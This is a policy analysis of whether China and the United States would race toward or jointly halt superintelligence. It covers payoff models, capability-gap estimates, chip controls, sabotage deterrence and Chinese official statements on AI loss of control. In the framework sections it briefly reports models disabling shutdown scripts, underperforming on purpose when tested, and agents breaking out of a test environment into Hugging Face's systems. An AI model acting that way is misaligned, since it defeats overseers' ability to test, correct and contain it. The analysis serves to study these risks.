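The value of 0.5 assigned to the ban is arbitrary. At C = 2, the laggard would keep any ban worth more than 0.21 to it, while the frontrunner would need one worth more than 0.53. The odds of winning may also understate the laggard's temptation to break the ban, because they assume that a frontrunner that had kept the ban could restart quickly and still win 62% of the time. If it had closed its laboratories, a secret Chinese project might be certain to win. With victory certain, racing would be worth 0.55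 to either country, more than the ban's 0.5, so both would be tempted. A country sure of winning would keep the ban only if C were above about 2.33. The LessWrong essay's rule gives the same answer. At that value of C, victory would be 0.5 better than the ban and disaster 2.83 worse, which is 5.7 times as much, and the critical risk at that ratio is 15%.

The two sides also want different agreements. The frontrunner values a careful pause at 0.88 and a ban at 0.50, while the laggard values the pause at 0.12 and the ban at 0.50. In this model, China should reject an American proposal that both countries slow down and proceed safely, but it should welcome a permanent ban, which Washington would be tempted to break. China's refusal of a pause would therefore reveal little about whether it would accept a ban.

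### The 15% risk and other simplifications

The results depend heavily on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues derive from surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction is often about 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control, but this is the share of researchers who see a danger, not the probability of the danger. An older survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The 15% figure is a reasonable guess between 5% and 31%, but the surveys don't compare a country that races with one that pauses, as the model requires.

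The same 0.15 also sets both the risk of racing and the speed that racing gains. If both were 0.05, the laggard in the worked example would join a pause only if C was above 5.9, and the frontrunner would be tempted to break a ban unless C was at least about 8.2. There is no evidence that a given amount of risk produces a fixed gain in speed. Some safety research makes AI more useful as well as safer, and some corner-cutting leads to failures that cause delays. The assumption that a pause removes all risk is also a convenient simplification. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, a mutual pause between equal rivals would need a C of 2.0 instead of 1.59 to be stable.

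Each country in the model chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice, whereas real governments can watch each other and change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a country would pause until further gains in safety were worth less than the risk of being overtaken. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, uses a dynamic model and finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. That is nearly the opposite of Subversion. The contrast suggests that the laggard's recklessness in the worked example comes partly from the assumption that the winner takes everything. Repeated dealings also allow bargains that are not possible when each side chooses only once. In *The IAEA Solution*, also from GovAI, a laggard can agree not to pursue one dangerous technology in return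 for the leader's discoveries in other fields, and under some conditions neither side has reason to break the deal.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one country builds superintelligence. But the loser might keep going and build its own unsafe system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take less care when the loser's failures can also cause a disaster, because each then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

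Treating each state as a single actor is a more serious simplification for this contest. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration also seeks re-election every four years, which can work against the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go, but in the United States the companies largely decide for themselves. A company that won would collect much of the profit and bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so American companies could keep racing even if C were high enough to make a halt the best choice for the country. In China, the top leader might value winning more than the rest of the Party would.

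Finally, Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries know C. To argue that fear of losing control is growing, they cite American opinion polls, open letters by researchers, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and new safety institutes in Britain, the United States and South Korea. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Little of this evidence concerns China's leaders, yet in the worked example, whether a pause can last depends on the laggard's estimate of C.

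## Whether being behind is a reason to halt or to press on

The trailing country in the last worked example had a 12% chance of winning a race and did better under a ban. That result assumed that the country was well behind and that the loser of a race would get nothing. However, measures of the gap between China and the United States differ, and analysts disagree about whether the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

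### How far behind China is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at only 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464.

The percentage means little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, voters' preferences would stay the same but the lead would shrink to 1.6%. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can climb the Arena ranking by adapting to the site without making their models more capable. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article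 in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford HAI had found a gap of 0.4% in February 2025.

Estimates in months are more useful, because they show how long ago American companies had the capabilities Chinese companies have now. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the British result.

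| Source | Chinese models compared with the American frontier | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British institute, from NDTV | Leading open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from Tom's Hardware | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

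Some of the disagreement comes from timing, and some from the choice of models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models. A Chinese model's score also rarely matches an American one, so researchers must choose which American model to compare it with. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that choosing the next stronger or the next weaker model changes the answer, and prefers to compare trend lines. CAISI's comparison covers only released models, so it understates the American lead if American laboratories hold back stronger systems for longer than Chinese laboratories do.

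The American lead seems to have narrowed until the summer of 2026 and then widened. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Stanford HAI's method would make that a 38% lead. Part of the lead comes from new tests in the index on which Chinese models do worse.

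China is much further behind in computing power. The United States has about 16 times as much. Nvidia's Rubin chip can perform 50 quadrillion operations a second when running a model, and Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. Chinese models trail by less than that, so either the estimate is too high or Chinese companies are making up the difference in other ways, such as learning from American models.

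China's electricity supply will not close the gap soon, though Aschenbrenner expects it to. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips and memory.

### Chip controls and the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced an exception to the restrictions on selling AI chips to China. It covered Nvidia's H200, which was roughly 18 months behind the company's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers,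 an outside tester in the United States had to check them, and the US government collected a 25% tariff.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that by May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that they held back after guidance from their own government. Several large internet companies did obtain about 10,000 chips each, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November, awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

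On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia gave no reason. The day before, Washington had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*).

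China's shortage of computing power is therefore partly its own choice. By one estimate, China added little more than a million AI chips of all kinds in 2024, so 600,000 H200s would have made a large difference. Engadget reported that officials feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American chips, besides wanting to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chan had said that buying as many H200s as possible would be one sign that China was secretly racing, but Beijing has done the opposite.

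### What a likely loser should want

A country that will probably lose a race to superintelligence should prefer that nobody races. Suppose China's position in a world without superintelligence is worth 50 points, and that the first superintelligence is decisive, so the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. With a 12% chance of winning, China can expect 12 points from a race, compared with 50 from a ban that preserves its present position. Even if there were no risk of losing control of a superintelligence, China would need a better than even chance of winning to prefer racing.

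Now suppose that the first superintelligence is not decisive. The technology adds 10 points to everyone's position, and coming first adds another 5 while coming second subtracts 5. The winner gets 65, the loser gets 55, and China can expect about 56 from a race. China would then rather come second than accept a ban. Only the danger of losing control could make it prefer the ban. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would leave everyone with 0, that happens once the chance of losing control exceeds about 11%.

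Few people make the likely-loser argument outright. The campaign group PauseAI comes close in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, saying that China should want a treaty if it guarantees that other nations will stop too. But PauseAI relies on that guarantee and does not mention China's weak position. Some of the people who most distrust Beijing dismiss Chinese calls for caution as the tactic of a country in second place. In doing so, they accept the argument's main premise, that such a country gains from a slowdown.

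Beijing has not acted like a government that expects to lose the race and wants a ban. In September 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Chinese officials and laboratories were concentrating on catching up, according to Mint (2026). Chinese leaders may not expect the first superintelligence to be decisive, or they may think they can still win. They may also have disliked the terms. Dario Amodei, who wanted the slowdown, also wanted Washington to keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China. In the extended model, a laggard can refuse such a slowdown and still want a ban.

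### Whether the first superintelligence would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's case for racing starts from the premise that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines a closely related claim, that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. He puts the probability of this claim at about 70%. He notes that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on how much more capable one side's systems are.

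A lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability if AI sped up its own development. If research ran ten times as fast and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. The leader could also use its advantage to interfere with its rival's projects, widening the gap further.

*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Staying far ahead is hard if each new level is harder to reach than the last and copying is easier than discovery. State-backed spies can probably steal models too. According to the paper, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale,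 and only level five would stop the most capable governments.

A large lead in AI would also have to become a military lead. Fearon doubts that this would work against a nuclear power, and Delaney notes that an attempt to disable an entire arsenal would probably miss some warheads, perhaps dozens. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia, so it has less room for losses. Manufacturing would also cause delay, because military strength depends partly on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories must build however good the designs are.

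Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a country can be much more powerful than its opponent and still fail to impose its will. The United States failed in this way in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Those wars show how hard it is to occupy and govern a country without unacceptable losses. They are less reassuring for a government that fears its rival could destroy its deterrent, or remove it from power without occupying the country.

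Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting how humans could defeat them. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something beyond human conception, and they answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. This is a fair warning against confidence in any particular defence, but it doesn't make a decisive advantage likely. It applies equally to Aschenbrenner's prediction that a lead of one to three years would be enough for one.

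The atomic bomb is the usual precedent. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Wang writes that unless superintelligence gives the United States a decisive advantage immediately, the country may lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb. Roggeveen notes that coming first mattered enormously during the Second World War, when the bomb's owner was fighting an enemy that had none. He thinks it is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. The comparison suggests that the value of coming first depends on what the winner is willing to do before its rival catches up.

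The strongest reason to expect a decisive advantage is an intelligence explosion, because it might leave rivals no time to copy the leader. But sudden progress also makes loss of control more likely, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state that can't control its system would have no advantage to use, so they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for a mutual halt. In their table, each side gets 1 if both race, and a side that halts alone gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With those numbers, however, racing is never worse than halting and is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will halt has reason to race. A mutual halt is stable only if racing alone is worth less than 3, which means giving more weight to loss of control than the table does.

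A superintelligence could therefore be dangerous to everyone without being useful to its owner, as Mateusz also points out. Chinese leaders who doubted that any state could dominate the world with AI would still have reason to want a ban if they thought nobody could control a superintelligence.

### Racing and following closely

If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was controllable and that the first one would be decisive, racing would make sense if they had a good chance of winning or no way to stop the other side. China's shortage of chips makes winning unlikely, but Zhipu is still trying. Mint reported that its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. A breakthrough that needed little computing power would improve such a company's chances, but American laboratories could use it too, on many more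 chips.

Following closely is the better choice if superintelligence is controllable but not decisive. The follower lets the leader pay for expensive experiments, copies what works, and puts its own money into using AI. In Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that American laboratories use enormous computing power to advance the frontier and that Chinese developers can learn from the results. One method is distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

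Publishing models openly is part of the same strategy. American chip controls led Chinese companies to favour open models built on "good enough" technology, according to DW (2026). With these models, the companies win users abroad without having to run every query on their own scarce chips.

Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models one to two years behind in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into robots, factories and weapons sooner. The essay argues that a government which believed in superintelligence would never be so relaxed about that delay. The handling of the H200s and Beijing's response to Anthropic's Mythos both fit that description. Mint reported that officials were alarmed by Mythos and pushed Chinese companies to match its ability to find security flaws. It also reported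 that Zhipu said in August, about four months after Anthropic announced the model, that it had done so.

A follower depends on the leader. It can distil only the models that the leader lets people use, and American companies have been strengthening their defences against distillation. It also needs enough computing power to run the models it copies. Delaney warns that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because the United States could run many more copies of them. If the leader loses control of a superintelligence, the follower suffers too, however careful it has been.

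### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A country that cannot keep up might try to stop the leader by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers would do this. It argues that a rival close to superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether it loses control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which would let it dominate everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no great power would try to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

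Unlike mutual assured destruction, under which a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, MAIM would require a state to strike first. The target might be a country that had not attacked anyone, and the state would be acting on what that country's unfinished project might become.

Delaney splits the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. The first is that China expects a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power (about 70%). The second is that, if so, China acts and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying the three gives roughly 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten would give 39%. The second estimate also depends on the third, since China is less likely to act if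 it expects the United States to fight.

Researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Delaney's own institute wrote critical replies to MAIM. Peter Wildeford and Delaney criticized it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, set out changes MAIM would need to work as deterrence. Delaney's later essay collects the main objections and the answers to them.

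**Observability.** Deterrence is easiest when both sides know which act will bring a response, such as a nuclear launch. AI development has no equivalent. The usual candidate, recursive self-improvement, is a matter of degree. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs so gradually that China never saw an obvious moment to act. Chinese spies might learn what American laboratories were doing and still misjudge what the finished system could do. If progress were too fast, China would notice too late, though if it were too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks months to years would probably give China time. He adds that uncertainty can itself deter. For example, Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft.

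**Escalation.** China would have to expect retaliation, especially for a physical attack on American soil. Because AI is now so central to the American economy and armed forces, Washington might see even a limited attack as the start of something larger. Rendall and colleagues base their doubts about attacking a nuclear power partly on Wildeford and Delaney and on a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. MAIM's defenders reply that China could begin with small, deniable acts and leave time for negotiation. But Washington may take Beijing's careful first step as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

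A Chinese attack on American AI might fail, or might cause only a brief delay while uniting Americans behind a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues list differing views on whether cyberattacks would be enough, from *Superintelligence Strategy*, Abecassis, and Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. Delaney thinks a determined China could do real damage, since computing power is concentrated in relatively few places. The United States could reduce that vulnerability over time, so the threat is probably stronger now than it will be later.

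Given these objections, MAIM is a poor reason to be confident that nobody will build superintelligence alone, but there is still a risk of war. Delaney's figures imply about a one-in-four chance that China would attack and the United States would give way, and a further chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not give way. Delaney also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to try sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

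Sabotage is most attractive when the leading country is about to gain a decisive advantage, copying has failed and the leading country refuses to negotiate. Before then, sabotage is more useful as a threat. If China attacked American projects while continuing with its own, Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown.

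### Bargaining from behind

A mutual halt is the best outcome for a country that is behind if it expects the first superintelligence to be decisive and doubts that it can win, or if it expects that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. But the further behind a country falls, the more it gains from a ban and the less its promise to stop is worth to the leader. If the American government felt sure of winning, it would give up little for a Chinese promise not to overtake it. It would have more reason to bargain if it feared sabotage or losing control of its own systems.

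China has a reason to keep up even if it wants a halt, because a close competitor has more to offer in negotiations. This makes its intentions hard to read, since it would train larger models and build better chips whether it was catching up to win or to negotiate.

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which some writers now treat as a model for controlling superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. Moscow refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. It could catch up because the American monopoly did not give Washington enough power to impose its terms.

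Chinese leaders who expect superintelligence to resemble the bomb would sensibly do the same, and their conduct so far suggests that they do expect this. American policy may change that calculation. Qian reports that people in Washington told her they wanted tighter chip controls and measures against distillation so that the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down comfortably. Those measures make it harder for China to follow closely behind, the one strategy that requires neither attacking the United States nor getting its agreement. If China could no longer follow closely and its leaders came to believe that the first superintelligence would be decisive, they would have to choose between bargaining and sabotage.

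## What Chinese officials and scientists say about losing control of AI

Whether China would join a halt depends heavily on how much its leaders fear losing control of AI. Nobody can measure that fear from speeches, but Chinese regulators have described the danger in stronger terms each year since 2024, and Xi Jinping and the Party press later began discussing it too.

### How to weigh a Chinese text

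How much a text reveals about policy depends on who issued it, whom it addresses, whether anyone has to obey it, and whether obeying it means giving up something the Party wants. The last factor matters most, because a government can praise caution insincerely without giving anything up. Public texts still deserve close reading because outsiders see little else. Victor (2024) notes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949.

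Ambiguous Chinese terms also make these statements hard to interpret. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a text on "AI *anquan*" may be about rogue AI, foreign hackers or forbidden political speech. *Kekong*, "controllable", is equally ambiguous. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a Party theory periodical, calls for "independent and controllable" AI, meaning AI that does not rely on foreign chips and software. The clearest term is *shikong*, "loss of control", although officials also use it for everyday errors, such as an AI office assistant deleting the wrong files.

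The table ranks the main texts from most to least informative about what the government will do.

| Text | Issuer | Main audience | Force | Cost of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Three government agencies | Chinese developers | Guidelines worded as requirements | Engineering work |
| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Foreign guests and Chinese officials | Sets direction, without specific duties | Depends on how officials apply it |
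| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | National standards committee | Companies and regulators | Guidance | Testing and safeguards |
| Article on AI and security, September 2026 | Minister of State Security | Cyberspace officials | None | None |
| Article on an "intelligence explosion", November 2026 | *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Party officials | None | None |
| Scientists' statements | Individuals | Colleagues, the public, foreigners | None | Little, unless the Party disagrees |
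| Davos speech, January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | Foreign business and political leaders | None | None |

Ding told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores, according to the April edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). His statement is weaker evidence than his rank suggests, because he was speaking to foreigners and committed China only to talks.

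The agent guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Users must keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These duties apply to products that carry out tasks for customers. None of the texts in the table requires a company to slow the training of a more capable model.

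### The safety framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, has rewritten its framework every September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The successive versions are the best record of how official thinking has changed.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* came out on 9 September 2024. CNA reported that the committee said it could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The framework presented this as a remote possibility, at the end of a long list. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as more like a "declaration" and notes that it grouped the scenario with job losses, data centres' electricity use and students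 losing their creativity by relying on AI.

In the second version, released on 15 September 2025, the committee added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained was meant to guard against risks to human survival. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the committee had also called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. Two governments could share the work of writing such guidelines.

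TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise themselves and undergo recursive self-improvement (*ziwo digui tisheng*). Two years earlier, the committee had treated this as a danger it could not rule out. The new preface also calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control.

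The committee also cited reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, performed badly on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment to attack a real company's systems. The last of these matches an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had called for particular vigilance about the same behaviour, according to CNA.

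Even so, the committee did not recommend restraint in research. It calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and asks for a tolerant attitude to research and development, combined with quick action against risks to the public, the state or human survival. It also lists the possibility that foreign countries will cut off China's supply of chips and software as an AI safety risk in its own right. Treating a chip shortage as a safety problem suggests that self-improving AI is not the committee's greatest fear.

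The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that it gives guidance but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The framework is also useful in diplomacy. A day after its release, the foreign ministry cited it when reporters asked about American warnings that AI could kill everyone (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

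The preface did little to constrain Chinese laboratories. On 17 September, three days after its release, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published the paper "The Last AI Built by Humans". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its road map. In the first stage, AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. By the last stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers asked for safeguards, including verified test environments, and gave no timetable. The Shanghai laboratory has state backing, so this was not private companies defying the government. Officials seem to want to pursue recursive self-improvement while monitoring it.

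### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

When Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He also called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version quoted in the July edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

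In the same speech he compared AI to a *qianlima*, the horse of Chinese legend that gallops a thousand li in a day, and said it must run both fast and steadily. Two days later, the website of *Qiushi* published a commentary on that line, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), which describes stability without speed as stagnation and speed without stability as recklessness. The risks it names are biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data. It does not mention Xi's worry about machines escaping control.

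Xi also objected to stretching the concept of national security. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong 2026), a later commentary on the same website, says countries should jointly oppose the overuse of national security in AI and should not put their own security above that of others. Chinese officials usually mean American export controls when they say this. Beijing therefore sees human control of AI and access to American chips as parts of one package. A proposal that treated advanced chips as dangerous goods would conflict with Xi's objection, even if it served his call for human control.

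In one sentence of the speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Zhong repeated the sentence almost word for word a week later, and TC260 put it into the third version of the framework in September. But TC260 had adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle ten months before Xi spoke. The idea seems to have moved up from technical advisers to Xi and then back down with his authority behind it. That sequence doesn't prove that the advisers persuaded him, since the incidents of 2026 might have done so without them.

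### The security minister's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the most detailed account of AI dangers by any senior Chinese official on 13 September 2026. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator. He listed six threats, which World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* gives in order:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and armies of fake accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare".
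2. AI makes it much cheaper to find software flaws and write malicious code.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies can collect state secrets and personal data on a larger scale.
4. Countries that lead in AI can use blacklists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. AI is developing faster than the rules that govern it.
6. AI is changing warfare, as American and Israeli operations against Iran had shown.

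Chen said the first threat could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", in the translation in NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that he did not mention human extinction. Puel (2026) likewise concludes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that the Party worries mainly about keeping political control.

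Chen's article focuses on spies and subversion partly because he runs a counter-intelligence ministry, so it is only weak evidence that nobody in the leadership fears runaway AI. It is better evidence of the leadership's priorities, because few ministers have more say over what counts as a threat to the state.

The article is also relevant to Tegmark's argument that the Party will forbid superintelligence because it cannot tolerate anything it does not control. In Chen's first three threats, people use AI against the Party, and the natural response is better defences and stronger Chinese models. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing was then rejecting American appeals for a slowdown. Only the fifth threat is close to the loss of control that Tegmark has in mind, and in discussing it Chen complains that regulation has fallen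 behind.

Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to Chinese networks. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, took this as a red line drawn before Xi's September visit to Washington. He told the New York Times that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with an adversary and would not compromise its political security or control of data for an international agreement. He may overstate this, since a government that feared American models would gain from an agreement that stopped them from improving. But his reading suggests which terms China would find hardest to accept, above all foreign access to Chinese data.

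### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November 2026, a few days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the official journal *Qiushi* published an article warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Jacques Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

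The article stands out more when compared with what the Party press had published earlier in the year. In June, Yang described panic about machines replacing humans as a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and argued that AI has no will of its own. In July, Wen (2026) drew on Marx and Confucius in *让技术永远成为人的工具*, an essay in *Qiushi* itself, to warn that people might surrender their judgement to algorithms. Wen was worried about human passivity, and proposed ethics reviews and better public education as remedies.

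The tone changed after the Hugging Face break-in. Zhong compared OpenAI's agents to a student who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. He also presented the view of the sceptic Yann LeCun, but concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. He blamed American laxity for the incident and said the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI. These four pieces have different authors, so the change may partly reflect who was asked to write. Still, editors at the Party's main theory journal chose in November to print a claim that a sister periodical had treated as confused in June.

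Thibodeau translates the article's key term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), as "intelligence explosion", but notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely as "intelligence burst". The usual Chinese term for the technical idea is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), in which *baozha* means an explosion like that of a bomb. *Baofa* can mean a volcanic eruption, an outbreak of disease or any sudden surge. On the looser reading, the article describes very fast progress in general and does not specifically claim that AI will build better AI in a loop.

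Chinese scientists' views make the looser reading plausible. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, more and more of them see self-improvement as a path to AGI, but they do not generally expect a rapid explosion driven by software alone. The choice of translation affects how much warning the author expects governments to have, but in both translations the danger is AI that pursues its own goals and threatens human survival.

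Thibodeau cautions that some readers may treat the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. The second caution matters more for the prospects of a halt. Someone who believed that AI might soon threaten human survival, and that no safeguard would work in time, would want to stop developing it. The official texts do not express the second belief. Xi, TC260 and Zhong all write as though monitoring, testing and emergency plans can keep AI under control. In terms of the payoff tables, they accept that losing control would be a disaster but seem to think its probability can be kept low. That view supports shared safety research much more than it supports a moratorium.

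### What the scientists say

Some of China's most prominent AI scientists have gone further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the near and long term. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, who heads the government's expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks. In March 2024 Yao, Xue and Zeng joined Western scientists in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A Chinese or American laboratory that fully automated its own research would violate that rule.

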